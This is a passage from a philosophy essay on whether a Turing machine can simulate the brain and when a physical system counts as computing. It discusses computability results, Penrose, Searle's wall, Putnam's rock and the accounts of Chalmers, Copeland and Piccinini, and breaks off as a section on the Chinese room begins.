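|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis M and the maximality thesis | Machines | Compute every function they generate | Open for physically possible machines |
| Modest thesis | Physical systems that compute | Compute the same functions | Open |
| Bold thesis | All physical systems | Compute exactly the functions they generate | False if any process is genuinely random |
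| Deutsch's principle, applied to Turing machines | Finitely realizable systems | Match their behaviour perfectly | False in classical physics |
| Deutsch–Wolfram thesis | Finite physical systems | Calculate their behaviour to any chosen accuracy | Open |

Searle's claim that a Turing machine can simulate the brain is weaker than the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis. A Turing machine might be able to simulate every brain even if some physical process near a black hole were uncomputable.

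### A neuron worked out by rote

A simple model of a neuron shows what approximation involves. Let *V* be the voltage across the cell's membrane, in millivolts above its resting level, and let *t* be the time in milliseconds. A steady input pushes the voltage up, while some of the charge leaks away. Suppose that

d*V*/d*t* = (15 − *V*)/10, with *V* = 0 at *t* = 0.

The left side is the rate at which the voltage rises. It starts at 1.5 millivolts per millisecond and falls towards zero as *V* approaches 15. The exact solution, *V* = 15(1 − e<sup>−*t*/10</sup>), gives 9.48 millivolts after 10 milliseconds.

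A clerk who did not know the solution could come close by treating the rate as constant for one millisecond at a time. After the first millisecond, *V* is 1.5. The rate is then (15 − 1.5)/10 = 1.35, so after the second millisecond *V* is 2.85. Ten rounds of this give 9.77. The result is too high because the true rate falls during each millisecond, whereas the clerk lowers it only at the end. Shorter steps reduce the error:

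| Length of step | Number of steps | Calculated voltage at 10 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 10 | 9.77 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 ms | 100 | 9.51 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 ms | 1,000 | 9.485 | 0.003 |

The error shrinks in proportion to the step size, so the clerk can make it as small as anyone likes. Reducing the error to a millionth of a millivolt would take a little under three million steps. Each step is a subtraction, a division, a multiplication and an addition, so the method is effective, and a Turing machine can carry it out. Scientists rely on methods like this because, as Piccinini notes, most systems of equations have no exact formula for a solution.

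The calculation does not show that the neuron computes its voltage. If we replace millivolts with degrees and milliseconds with minutes, the same equation could describe a glass of cold milk warming in a room at 15 °C, and the milk no more computes its temperature than a falling stone computes its speed. The steps are part of the clerk's method, while the voltage and the temperature both rise smoothly.

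The calculation also doesn't show that the equation is true of any real neuron. Shorter steps bring the clerk closer to the equation's solution, but they can't correct for anything the equation leaves out. Simulating a brain would take the right equations as well as a good method for solving them.

Whether a Turing machine can simulate the brain also depends on how accurate the simulation must be. Piccinini points out that if any approximation counts, however poor, it is trivially true that computers can approximate every system. A reasonable standard might be that the simulation differs from the brain no more than the brain differs from itself when the same situation arises twice.

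### Real numbers, randomness and chaos

If the voltage really varies continuously, its exact value at any moment is probably a number no Turing machine can compute. This issue extends beyond the simple model. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) classifies models of spiking neurons as continuous in both their quantities and their time. The obvious reply is that a simulation needs only enough digits for the accuracy required, as in the clerk's calculation.

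A system might, however, use all the digits of a real number. Hava Siegelmann has described neural networks in which the strength of a connection can be any real number. Suppose that one strength is a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the successive values of the halting function. A network that could read off these digits would generate that function. With suitable connection strengths, such networks can generate every function from strings of symbols to strings of symbols.

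These networks get their power from the constant, which already contains all the answers and must be exact. Random variation of one part in a thousand would obscure everything after about the tenth binary digit, and a Turing machine can store ten digits. Real synapses are chemical devices that work at body temperature, so there is little reason to think that their connection strengths are stable to hundreds of digits, or that they have any means of reading those digits.

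Genuine randomness is a better objection, and it refutes the Bold thesis. Suppose a synapse releases its transmitter on 30 per cent of the spikes that reach it, purely by chance. A Turing machine can calculate the probability of any pattern, such as 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063 for a release, a failure and another release, but it cannot calculate which pattern will occur. If the spikes continued for ever, the chance that any Turing machine would produce the same sequence would be zero, because there are only as many Turing machines as whole numbers.

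Aaronson, in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, allows for randomness by asking only that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process "at least probabilistically". A machine with a supply of random digits can produce each pattern of neurotransmitter release with the same probability as a synapse. It will not reproduce a particular run of the synapse, but the synapse would not repeat that run either. The random digits do not let the machine compute any new functions. If a program always stops and gives the right answer for most random digits, an ordinary Turing machine can try all the possible digits and take the majority answer.

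Chaos makes a system hard to simulate even without randomness. Small differences in a chaotic system grow until they affect all of it. Suppose a simulation starts with an error of 10<sup>−16</sup>, about the size of the rounding errors in an ordinary computer, and the error doubles at each step. After 53 steps it is 2<sup>53</sup> × 10<sup>−16</sup>, or about 0.9. If the simulated quantities are about that size, we can no longer learn anything about that particular system from the simulation. Piccinini concludes that one can approximate the course of a chaotic system only for a relatively short time.

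This limits what we can predict, but it need not prevent simulation, because the simulation thesis allows a Turing machine as much memory as it needs. If errors double at each step, a thousand more steps require a thousand more binary digits of precision at the start, or about 300 decimal places, which the machine can easily store. But nobody can measure a brain to 300 decimal places, so if brains are chaotic, we could not expect to forecast what a particular person will be thinking next month.

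For many purposes, simulating a typical run of the brain is enough. A simulation that starts from a state indistinguishable from the brain's will produce a history that the brain could have had. If we want to know how a Chinese speaker answers questions, it hardly matters that the simulated speaker chooses different words from the real one, since the real speaker might have chosen them too.

### A wave that no machine can calculate

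These replies assume that if a system starts in a computable state, its later states are computable too. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that this can fail for the wave equation, which describes sound, light and other waves. They found a starting wave that a Turing machine can calculate to any accuracy, but that develops into one no Turing machine can calculate.

The effect depends on waves converging on a point. Suppose a wave in three dimensions starts at rest, with the same height *f*(*r*) everywhere at distance *r* from a centre. If it travels at speed 1, its height at the centre after time *t* is *f*(*t*) + *t* × *f*′(*t*), where *f*′ is the slope of the starting wave. So the starting slope at distance *t* contributes to the height at the centre at time *t*.

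A wave can have a computable height and an uncomputable slope. We can construct one by running all Turing machines in turn and adding a ripple to the starting wave each time one halts. The *n*th ripple is at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> high and has a slope of 2<sup>−*k*</sup> at distance 1, where *k* is the number of the machine that halted. The first twenty ripples give the height to within a millionth, because the rest add less than that in total. But we can't calculate the slope to a given accuracy by stopping after a fixed number of ripples, because a machine with a low number may halt after a very long time and add a lot to the total. Anyone who could calculate the total slope could work out which machines halt. At time 1 this slope becomes part of the wave's height at the centre.

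This does not happen to the wave's height in one dimension. D'Alembert's eighteenth-century solution, which *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) quotes, uses only the heights of the starting wave and an integral of its starting velocity, not the wave's slope.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied that the result depends on what information the machine receives about the starting wave. If it receives better and better approximations to the slope as well as the height, it can calculate the later heights to any accuracy. The online encyclopedia nLab lists their proofs that wave motion is computable in this sense, and the corresponding results for the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics. The example also fails if we measure how close two waves are by the energy of their difference. Energy depends on slopes, so approximating the starting wave then means approximating its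 slopes too.

In *non-computable waves*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Weihrauch considers whether anyone could use waves to build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. The builder would have to prepare infinitely many ripples, with no lower limit on their height. This is impossible in air or water, because the wave equation stops being accurate at the scale of molecules. It is still unknown whether any physical system could start in such a state.

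*On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) shows that no algorithm can tell, for every computable starting wave, whether the solution at a chosen point and time is computable. A simulation program therefore could not always detect the cases in which it was bound to fail. This would matter in practice only if starting waves with non-computable solutions occurred.

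I see no reason to expect them in brains.

The usual models of single neurons are ordinary differential equations, like the one the clerk solved, and have no waves that could converge on a point. Pour-El and Richards also found an uncomputable example among ordinary differential equations in 1979, but that equation has more than one solution from the same starting point. When a computable equation of this kind has exactly one solution, a Turing machine can calculate it.

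### Questions about what a system will ever do

Other uncomputability results concern a system's long-run or large-scale properties. One is about the spectral gap, the gap between a material's lowest energy level and the next one up. Some materials have this gap, while in others the energies run on continuously from the lowest. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf published a proof that no algorithm can always tell, from a description of how neighbouring particles interact, whether a material has a gap. The proof encodes the halting problem in the interactions, so that whether the material has a gap depends on whether a certain Turing machine halts.

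Copeland and Shagrir use the name "Total thesis" for the claim that a Turing machine can calculate *every* aspect of a physical system's behaviour. The spectral gap may be a counterexample, although Cubitt and colleagues admit that their materials are artificial. A universal Turing machine is a simpler counterexample, if we count it as a physical system. We can calculate its state after any number of steps, but no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether it will ever stop.

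Both examples are consistent with the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, because simulating a system does not require answering every question about its whole future. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold makes this point in *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, calling such cases routine since the state at any given time is still a computable function of the starting state. A brain has finitely many parts and lasts for a finite time, so a simulation needs to calculate only a finite part of its history. The spectral gap results, by contrast, concern materials of unlimited size.

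### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

An accelerating Turing machine would generate the halting function without an oracle. It takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on, so it finishes infinitely many steps within two moments. To find out whether the *n*th Turing machine halts, it writes 0 on a reserved square and then simulates that machine. If the simulated machine halts, the accelerating machine changes the 0 to 1. After two moments, the square contains 1 if the *n*th machine halts and 0 if it doesn't.

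The accelerating machine is another conceivable counterexample to the maximality thesis, but its parts would have to move faster without limit, which relativity forbids. Bournez and Pouly describe a similar effect in mathematical models that combine a digital controller with a continuous process, where the controller can switch infinitely often in a finite time. This infinite switching is often only an artefact of the model.

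A relativistic computer avoids the speed limit by using gravity's effect on time. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, an observer can travel so that the infinite future of a computer left behind fits into a finite part of the observer's own time. The computer simulates the *n*th Turing machine and sends a signal if that machine halts. If no signal has arrived by the end of that finite time, the observer knows that the machine never halts. In the best-known proposal, the observer falls into a large rotating black hole. István Németi and colleagues say that their version does not conflict with accepted scientific principles and that people might build one some day.

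Even if a machine could compute more than a Turing machine by speeding up without limit or exploiting differences in gravity, brains do neither. A neuron needs about a millisecond to recover between spikes, and neighbouring neurons are subject to practically the same gravity. Piccinini considers proposals for such machines useful for thinking about the foundations of physics, but sees little reason to believe that neural mechanisms have access to the exotic resources they require.

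### Penrose's argument from Gödel

Penrose has a more direct reason for thinking that no Turing machine can simulate the brain. He argues that mathematicians can do something that no Turing machine can do. The philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961. In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose that some Turing machine *F* lists exactly the statements of arithmetic that human mathematicians can prove.
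2. Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct, from the rules of any consistent system of this kind, a true statement *G* that the system cannot prove.
3. Mathematicians can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
4. So mathematicians can prove a statement that *F* does not list, which contradicts the first step.

The standard objection is to step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, mathematicians would also have to know that *F* is consistent. A program that captured all of human mathematical ability would be enormous, and nobody knows how they could establish that it never leads to a contradiction. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.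 So a Turing machine might match the mathematicians' ability even though they could never prove that it was consistent.

Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that they know their settled methods are sound. In 1994 he gave a version of the argument that begins with a mathematician supposing "I am *F*". Since the mathematician knows their own methods are sound, they can infer that *F* is sound and therefore that *G* is true. Chalmers answered in 1995 that assuming we know our own methods to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines. If he is right, Penrose has refuted that assumption rather than the view that a Turing machine can match us.

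Copeland observes that Penrose's argument, if it worked, would also apply to machines more powerful than Turing machines. A version of Gödel's result holds for O-machines, so one could replace *F* with an O-machine and reach the same contradiction. It would follow that the brain can do something that even a machine with a halting oracle cannot, and likewise for more powerful oracles. Penrose therefore needs much more from physics than one uncomputable process.

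Penrose thinks that the collapse of the quantum state, in which a range of possibilities gives way to one definite result, is uncomputable and caused by gravity. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he has suggested that neurons use this collapse in their microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes. But in every experiment so far, quantum results have followed the usual probabilities, and a Turing machine with random digits can sample from those. Without the argument from Gödel, there is little reason to expect microtubules to be different.

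### Undecidability and the simulated universe

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) extend Penrose's reasoning from the mind to the universe. They consider a future theory of quantum gravity that consists of finitely many axioms and rules of inference. By Gödel's theorem, if this theory is consistent and includes arithmetic, it cannot prove every true statement in its language. They take the unprovable truths to include physical facts, such as the detailed states of particular black holes. They conclude that no algorithm can generate the whole of physics, that a complete theory would need a "non-algorithmic" source of truths, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

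Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that those who argue that the universe cannot be simulated confuse what a theory can prove with what a process can do. The Game of Life follows a simple rule, and no algorithm can decide for every pattern whether it will eventually become stable. A computer can still run the game, because it can work out each step without that answer. To make their case, they would have to find a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to such a question.

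This is a good reply, although Redden adds that no proposed hypercomputer has been shown to be physically realizable "due to the Church-Turing thesis". The thesis is about what a human clerk can compute by following rules, so it doesn't explain this. No hypercomputer has been shown to be realizable because nobody has found a suitable physical process.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objects that Faizal and colleagues assume what they need to prove. She writes, as quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, "We have never measured any quantity that is provably uncomputable." Faizal and colleagues cite undecidability results, such as that for the spectral gap, as evidence, but those results concern whole families of idealised systems. They also use the Lucas–Penrose argument to argue that human understanding can reach truths beyond formal proof, so the problems with that argument apply to their case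 too.

Aaronson separates three questions that are often confused: whether computers can simulate known physics by known methods, whether a Turing machine can simulate any physical process at all, and whether our universe is a simulation run in another universe. He sees no interesting implications among them. The laws of physics could be computable without anyone computing them, and if they were uncomputable, our universe could still be a simulation run on hypercomputers.

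*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert 2024, revised March 2026) states the second question precisely. On Wolpert's definition, the physical Church–Turing thesis holds for a universe, or part of one, if a computable function gives its later state from its starting state and the time elapsed. He proves that a universe that can contain a universal computer can simulate any universe for which the thesis holds. The brain could count as such a part if a sufficiently detailed description of it in discrete steps is adequate. But the theorem assumes that the simulated system is computable, and Wolpert explicitly does not assume that our own universe is.

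### What known physics implies for brains

The general rules of quantum mechanics allow uncomputable processes. They require an isolated system to evolve unitarily, which means roughly that its evolution is reversible and keeps the total probability at one. One uncomputable process would take a number *n* and a stored bit, and flip the bit if the *n*th Turing machine halts. Doing this twice restores the original state, so the process is reversible, and the rules allow it. Whether such processes exist depends on the actual forces in nature.

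In 1983 the mathematician John Baez proved that a Turing machine can compute the quantum evolution of any number of charged particles that attract and repel one another electrically (cited in Pratt, 2008, *Gödel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*). Nearly everything that happens in a neuron, from the opening of a channel to the release of a transmitter, consists of electrons and atomic nuclei interacting in this way. The proof leaves out magnetism and the effects of relativity, and the machine must be given a computable description of the starting state. The calculation would also take impossibly long even for a single synapse, but the simulation thesis sets no limit on time.

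Simulating the rest of known physics is harder. The Standard Model, the best theory of particles, treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. When physicists simulate such a theory on a grid of points, every left-handed particle acquires a right-handed double, however fine the grid. The physicist David Tong has used this problem, called fermion doubling, to argue that we do not live in a simulation. Aaronson thinks it is almost certainly not a fundamental obstacle, and notes that Tong himself calls the argument "clickbait". Physicists have ways around the problem, such as adding an extra dimension to the grid, but no proof that any of them always works. The problem matters even less for brains, because the difference between left and right shows up in the weak nuclear force, which plays almost no part in how neurons work.

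There is a good case that a Turing machine can simulate the brain to any useful accuracy, with random digits if necessary. Computable theories have successfully described the matter that brains are made of, and no known process in the brain requires anything more. This makes Searle's answer probable, but no theorem of logic proves it.

Deutsch describes possible evidence for the other side. Suppose a new physical theory implied that a certain device always correctly determines whether a program will halt. If the device indicated that a program would run forever and an ordinary computer then ran that program to its end, the theory would be refuted. If this never happened, and the theory also passed tests of its other predictions, we would have the same kind of reason to trust the device as we have to trust a pocket calculator, because we would believe the physics behind its design. Neuroscientists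 could in principle find such a device in a brain.

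## When does a physical system count as computing?

A Turing machine can probably simulate a brain, but it can also simulate a glass of milk warming up, and few people would say that the milk computes. *Computation in Context* (2024) points out that "computational model" can mean any model that scientists run on a computer, or a model on which the thing modelled is itself computing. Computationalists need the brain itself to compute, so they need a condition for computing that brains meet and warming milk does not. In his 1990 lecture, Searle argued that no fact of physics could supply one.

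### Searle's wall

Searle points out that Turing defined computation in terms of symbols such as 0 and 1, but a physical computer contains voltages rather than numerals, and engineers decide which voltage counts as 1. Computers could also be made from other materials. The philosopher Ned Block described logic gates made from cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a Turing machine made of trained pigeons.

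Defenders of computationalism accept that the same program can run on different materials, because one can also make a carburettor from brass or steel. Searle replies that a carburettor is defined by a physical effect, so it can only be made from materials that produce that effect. The textbook definition of a computer, however, covers anything that someone can describe in terms of 0s and 1s, which he argues is everything. For any program, he says, some sufficiently complex object implements it under some description. His example is a wall whose molecules run WordStar. If the wall were big enough, it would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

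Searle did not prove this or rest his case on it. He thought a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the program's states to cause one another. His deeper objection is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Unlike a rock's mass, a voltage's status as a 1 depends on someone treating it as one. He compares this to finding a natural object shaped like a chair, which would not function as a chair until someone used it or regarded it as one. Similarly, he says, we might discover that events in a brain have exactly the pattern of the text editor vi, but the brain would not be running vi unless someone assigned it that interpretation.

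Searle argues that, on the standard definition of computing, even a wall runs programs. A stricter definition might exclude the wall. But he also argues that an object computes only if somebody interprets it as computing, just as an object is a chair only if somebody treats it as one. If that is right, a stricter definition won't help, because computing would still depend on an interpreter.

### Putnam's rock

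Hilary Putnam once proposed that mental states are computational, but he later turned against the idea. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he offered a proof of something like Searle's claim. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof and then argues against it.

A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that determines the next state. Putnam begins with automata that receive no input. He also assumes that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice, because the changing radiation and gravity that reach it always leave it slightly different. For example, the object could be a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and the automaton could alternate forever between two states, A and B.

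1. Divide the time into seven intervals of one minute. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*<sub>2</sub> the set for the second minute, and so on. Since the rock never repeats a state, the sets do not overlap.
2. Define a physical state *a*, which the rock is in whenever it is in *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub>, *s*<sub>5</sub> or *s*<sub>7</sub>, and a physical state *b*, which it is in whenever it is in *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>4</sub> or *s*<sub>6</sub>.
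3. Let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton's rule requires.

The method works for any such automaton and any ordinary object, so if running the right automaton were enough for having a mind, every rock would have a mind.

Chalmers thinks the proof's main problem is that it covers only what the rock happened to do. He doesn't object that *a* and *b* are artificial groupings of unrelated states, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

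### A rock that seems to count

A smaller example with inputs shows the problem. Suppose a machine counts taps in threes, using three states, A, B and C. Each hour it receives one tap or none. A tap moves it to the next state, or from C back to A. Without a tap, it stays where it is.

Suppose the sun warms a rock from 20 °C at noon to 21 °C at one o'clock and 22 °C at two, and someone taps it at half past twelve and half past one. If 20 °C stands for A, 21 °C for B and 22 °C for C, the rock goes from A to B to C, just as the machine does when it receives two taps. But the machine has six rules, and these changes match only two of them.

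| The machine's rule | What the rock does |
|---|---|
| In A, on a tap, go to B | Warms from 20 °C to 21 °C, as required |
| In B, on a tap, go to C | Warms from 21 °C to 22 °C, as required |
| In C, on a tap, go to A | Would warm to 23 °C, which stands for nothing yet |
| In A, with no tap, stay in A | Would warm to 21 °C, which stands for B |
| In B, with no tap, stay in B | Would warm to 22 °C, which stands for C |
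| In C, with no tap, stay in C | Would warm to 23 °C, which stands for nothing yet |

Extending the mapping does not help, because the taps do not affect the rock's temperature. The rock will reach 23 °C at three o'clock whether or not anyone taps it a third time, so 23 °C would have to stand for A in one case and C in the other. The match depended on our knowing in advance which taps would come.

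### Chalmers: reliable transitions and separate parts

Chalmers therefore requires an implementation to support counterfactuals. For every rule of the machine, if the system were in the corresponding physical state and received the corresponding input, it would have to go into the right next state. Putnam's rock fails this condition even for the transitions it went through, because a passing cloud might have sent it into a state outside the mapping.

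Chalmers then repairs Putnam's proof. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. He shows that any such object implements every automaton without inputs, including the transitions the automaton would have made from other states. Since most objects contain parts that can serve as a clock and a dial, he concludes that these automata, which can only go through a fixed sequence of states, are too simple to describe a mind.

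Requiring inputs rules out many objects, but not enough. Suppose that each tap chips the rock. If no chips stand for A, one chip for B, two for C, three for A again, and so on, the chipped rock will satisfy all six rules. Counting this as computing seems fair, since a row of chips is a tally. But the definition also admits absurd cases when an object records its inputs. Imagine a machine that tests whether each number it receives is prime and then prints 0 regardless. On the definition so far, a device that always prints 0 would also implement this machine if it had a dial and kept a list of its inputs, even though it never tests a number.

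Chalmers responds by describing computations as having many components and requiring each component to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must be able to vary independently and must affect one another as the program specifies. A computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10<sup>1000</sup> overall states, and the system must respond correctly in each. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do so at less than one in (10<sup>1000</sup>) to the power 10<sup>1000</sup>. Searle's wall almost certainly does not run WordStar by this standard.

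The definition still has flaws, as Chalmers admits. It lets in a bizarre system in which every component stores the complete history of all the others. With three components, the stored records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times longer after a hundred steps. Nobody will ever encounter such a system, but Chalmers would like to exclude it in principle. The definition may also be too strict, because an ordinary computer with virtual memory moves its data around, so a component of the program has no fixed physical region of its own.

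Believers in strong AI face a more troubling problem. Chalmers cites an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose we block a connection in a part of the system that is currently idle. What is actually happening stays the same, but some of the counterfactuals become false, so the system no longer implements the program. If consciousness depends on implementing the program, it seems we could alter or extinguish it by tampering with something that was doing nothing. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) also raises this kind of objection against Chalmers. A computationalist who wants only to explain behaviour can ignore it, because an explanation of how someone does long division should also cover sums they were not given.

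### Copeland: honest and dishonest labels

*What is computation?* (Copeland 1996) starts from the idea that to compute is to execute an algorithm. An algorithm needs an architecture, which is a set of basic operations available to it. A physical object computes if we can label its parts so that a description of the algorithm and architecture is true of it.

Copeland agrees that, without limits on the labelling, any object with enough distinguishable parts computes anything, and he calls this result Searle's theorem. In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz (1998) reconstructs the proof. Someone runs WordStar on a real computer, records its register contents at every step, and then labels regions of a wall to match the record, so all of the computing takes place in the real computer.

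Copeland calls such labellings nonstandard. An "honest" labelling must not be constructed after the event, and it must also be right about what would have happened in other circumstances. Anyone who claimed that the warming rock counts taps would have to say before three o'clock what 23 °C stands for. That label would then be wrong either if there were a third tap or if there weren't.

Scheutz replies that a wall can be a genuine model of a finite-state automaton. He labels whatever is happening at the wall's surface at the *n*th step with the *n*th input, whatever that input is, and says this fixes the labels for all possible inputs in advance. He considers the requirement about counterfactuals vacuously satisfied, because the labelling is defined only for a particular string of inputs. But this has the same flaw as the rock example. The label "tap" goes to whatever the surface is doing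 in an hour when the machine receives a tap, so the wall need not respond to anything.

Copeland's own account, though, makes whether a wall computes depend partly on when someone chose the labels. That is a fact about the person, and it is not clear why it should matter. The condition about counterfactuals seems to be the main reason his account excludes the wall.

Copeland also wants to deny that the solar system computes its own orbits. A typical algorithm for calculating orbits includes an instruction to shift the digits in a register one place to the right, and the solar system has no registers. Campbell and Yang argue in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* that every deterministic physical system nevertheless meets Copeland's conditions. If so, his account is as permissive as Chalmers's, on which every object computes something, even if it only implements the trivial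 automaton with a single state.

### Piccinini: computing as a function

Piccinini excludes rocks and planets by appealing to function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, he holds that a computing system is a mechanism with the function of processing something, such as voltages or strings of digits, by rules that respond only to differences between the parts of what is processed and not to the particular material. A rock doesn't compute because it has no function, and a stomach doesn't because its function depends on the chemistry of food.

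Piccinini's account also explains how a system can miscompute. Suppose a faulty calculator prints 5 when someone enters 2 + 2. If computing is only a matter of causal structure, the calculator is correctly computing some other mathematical function. On Piccinini's account, it has miscomputed, because its function is to add.

Piccinini's account requires functions to be objective. This is easy enough to accept for a calculator, which somebody designed to add, but nobody designed the brain. Campbell and Yang call the assumption that a theory of objective functions is available "a heroic one". Searle would not grant it, since he wrote in 1995 that hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, but that pumping is their *function* only relative to our values. Piccinini's account therefore moves the argument from symbols to functions. That is still progress, because physiologists already say that hearts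 malfunction, and a computationalist who says the same of brains introduces no new mystery.

A more recent proposal by Neal Anderson and Piccinini does not rely on functions. It requires that a system's exact physical state reveal no more about the rest of the computation than its computational state does. Putnam's rock fails this test. Both *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> count as A, but knowing that the rock is in *s*<sub>5</sub> tells us that only two steps remain, which we could not learn from knowing only that it is in A.

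Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, accepts that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective. The usual tests, such as processing information or following rules that ignore meaning, do not distinguish computers from stomachs, planets and washing machines. He thinks scientists treat the brain as a computer because they want to explain tasks that they define by what the brain represents. But he rejects Searle's conclusion that there is nothing to discover, because what a brain represents may not depend on any observer. If it did, his account would explain minds by computation and computation by the minds that interpret it, a circularity that Campbell and Yang object to in accounts like his.

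### Who reads the symbols?

Searle expects computationalists to look for the missing interpreter inside the head, and thinks most do so without noticing. The neuroscientist David Marr, for instance, described vision as a process that turns a flat image on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the scene. Searle asks who reads the description. If an inner agent reads it, the theory contains a homunculus, which Dennett's own rule forbids.

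Dennett answers by breaking the agent's job into simpler and simpler ones. A computer multiplies six by eight by adding, adds by converting the numbers to binary, and handles binary numbers with switches that flip between two positions. Searle objects that even at the lowest level, somebody has to treat the switch's positions as 0 and 1. The user of an ordinary computer does this, but the brain has no user. Without one, he says, the visual system no more computes the shape of an object than a nail computes how far to go into the board.

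Chalmers's account suggests a reply. Two positions of a switch differ in the relevant way if the rest of the circuit responds differently to them, whether or not anybody calls them 0 and 1. Similarly, the "reader" of Marr's description could be the parts of the brain that guide the hand towards the object.

Searle also objects that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the matter that has it. He cites a 1959 study of the frog's visual system that used only anatomy and physiology to explain how certain cells detect the edges of moving objects, and remarks that nobody thought it had left out the frog's program. He allows that we can say a computer did something because it was running vi, but only because a programmer intended it to run vi.

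This is too strong. A key's shape exerts no force beyond that of the metal, but it explains why a copy in another metal also opens the lock. Similarly, if systems made of different materials behave alike because they share an organisation, that organisation helps explain their behaviour. Searle's example does show that this has to be established case by case, and that a good account of the cells may leave nothing for a program to explain.

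### What follows for the brain

The argument that the brain computes because a Turing machine can simulate it works only if everything a Turing machine can simulate computes. In that case milk computes too, and we have learned nothing about brains that isn't also true of milk. If only some things compute, as Piccinini believes, the argument fails, because milk can be simulated but does not compute.

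Those who think everything computes can still say something informative about the mind, but only by specifying which computation it performs. Campbell and Yang urge computationalists to accept that rocks compute, arguing that a technical term need not match ordinary usage. They stress that a brain and a rock compute very different things. Chalmers agrees that everything computes something, and relies on his sufficiency claim to distinguish minds from stomachs.

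It is hard to say which computation a physical system performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can model a galaxy or a brain with large or small cells and short or long time steps, and that every accurate model gives another computation the system might be said to perform. The problem is worse for strong AI, because, as Shagrir argued in a later paper, one system can implement several complex automata at once and might then have several minds. Chalmers accepts something like this for a computer that runs two sufficiently sophisticated AI programs together. It is harder to accept for a brain, which we would like to have exactly one mind.

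### Do Searle's two arguments fit together?

In the Chinese room, Searle runs a program without understanding Chinese. In 1990 he argued that whether anything runs a program depends on an observer. He recognised the tension. He wrote that in 1980 he had wrongly assumed that describing a computer in terms of syntax was unproblematic, and that he should have seen the mistake ten years earlier.

The arguments are consistent if we read Searle as granting his opponents, in the earlier one, that computers really do run programs, and arguing that running a program would still not be enough for understanding. In the later argument he withdraws that assumption. The example of the man in the room still works, because Searle thinks a program is intrinsic to a system only when a person consciously follows its rules. By this later standard, the man runs the program more genuinely than any computer does.

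Searle's later argument would make even the Chinese room argument unnecessary. Whether someone understands Chinese does not depend on what an observer thinks. If whether a system runs a program does depend on what an observer thinks, then understanding cannot consist in running a program.

*Searle's Wall* raises a different worry, that Searle's treatment of computation is incoherent and implies that nothing computes, not even a personal computer. Some of his remarks invite this worry, such as his claim that a mechanical computer does not literally follow rules. The philosopher Preston offers a more charitable reading, on which computers do literally compute, but only because people have assigned labels to their states. This reading fits Searle's remark that the user of a shop-bought computer is its homunculus. It also fits his wall example, since he says the wall runs WordStar "on the standard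 textbook definition", the definition he is trying to discredit, and nobody uses a wall as a word processor.

On this reading Searle's position is consistent, but he still has to show that a causal pattern like the one Chalmers describes does not count as computing unless somebody uses it. His comparison with chairs does not show this, because being a chair plainly depends on use, and the dispute is over whether running a program does too. If Chalmers is right that it doesn't, Searle loses the quick argument against strong AI but keeps the Chinese room argument, where he granted from the start that the program was really running.

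## Does running the right program produce understanding?

Searle's argument assumes a program that gives every answer a Chinese speaker would give. In 2001 one of his critics, Robert Damper, dismissed such a program as science fiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Large language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, but their fluency doesn't help answer Searle's question, which is whether a program that already answers perfectly also understands.

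### The same answers by different routes

Computability theory cannot settle whether such a program understands Chinese, because it deals with functions, and very different procedures can compute the same function. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes a program that multiplies by repeated addition, using three registers, M, N and A. To multiply 7 by 4, we put 7 in M, 4 in N and 0 in A. The program checks whether N contains 0. If not, it subtracts 1 from N, adds the number in M to A, and checks again.

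| Times round the loop | N | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 |

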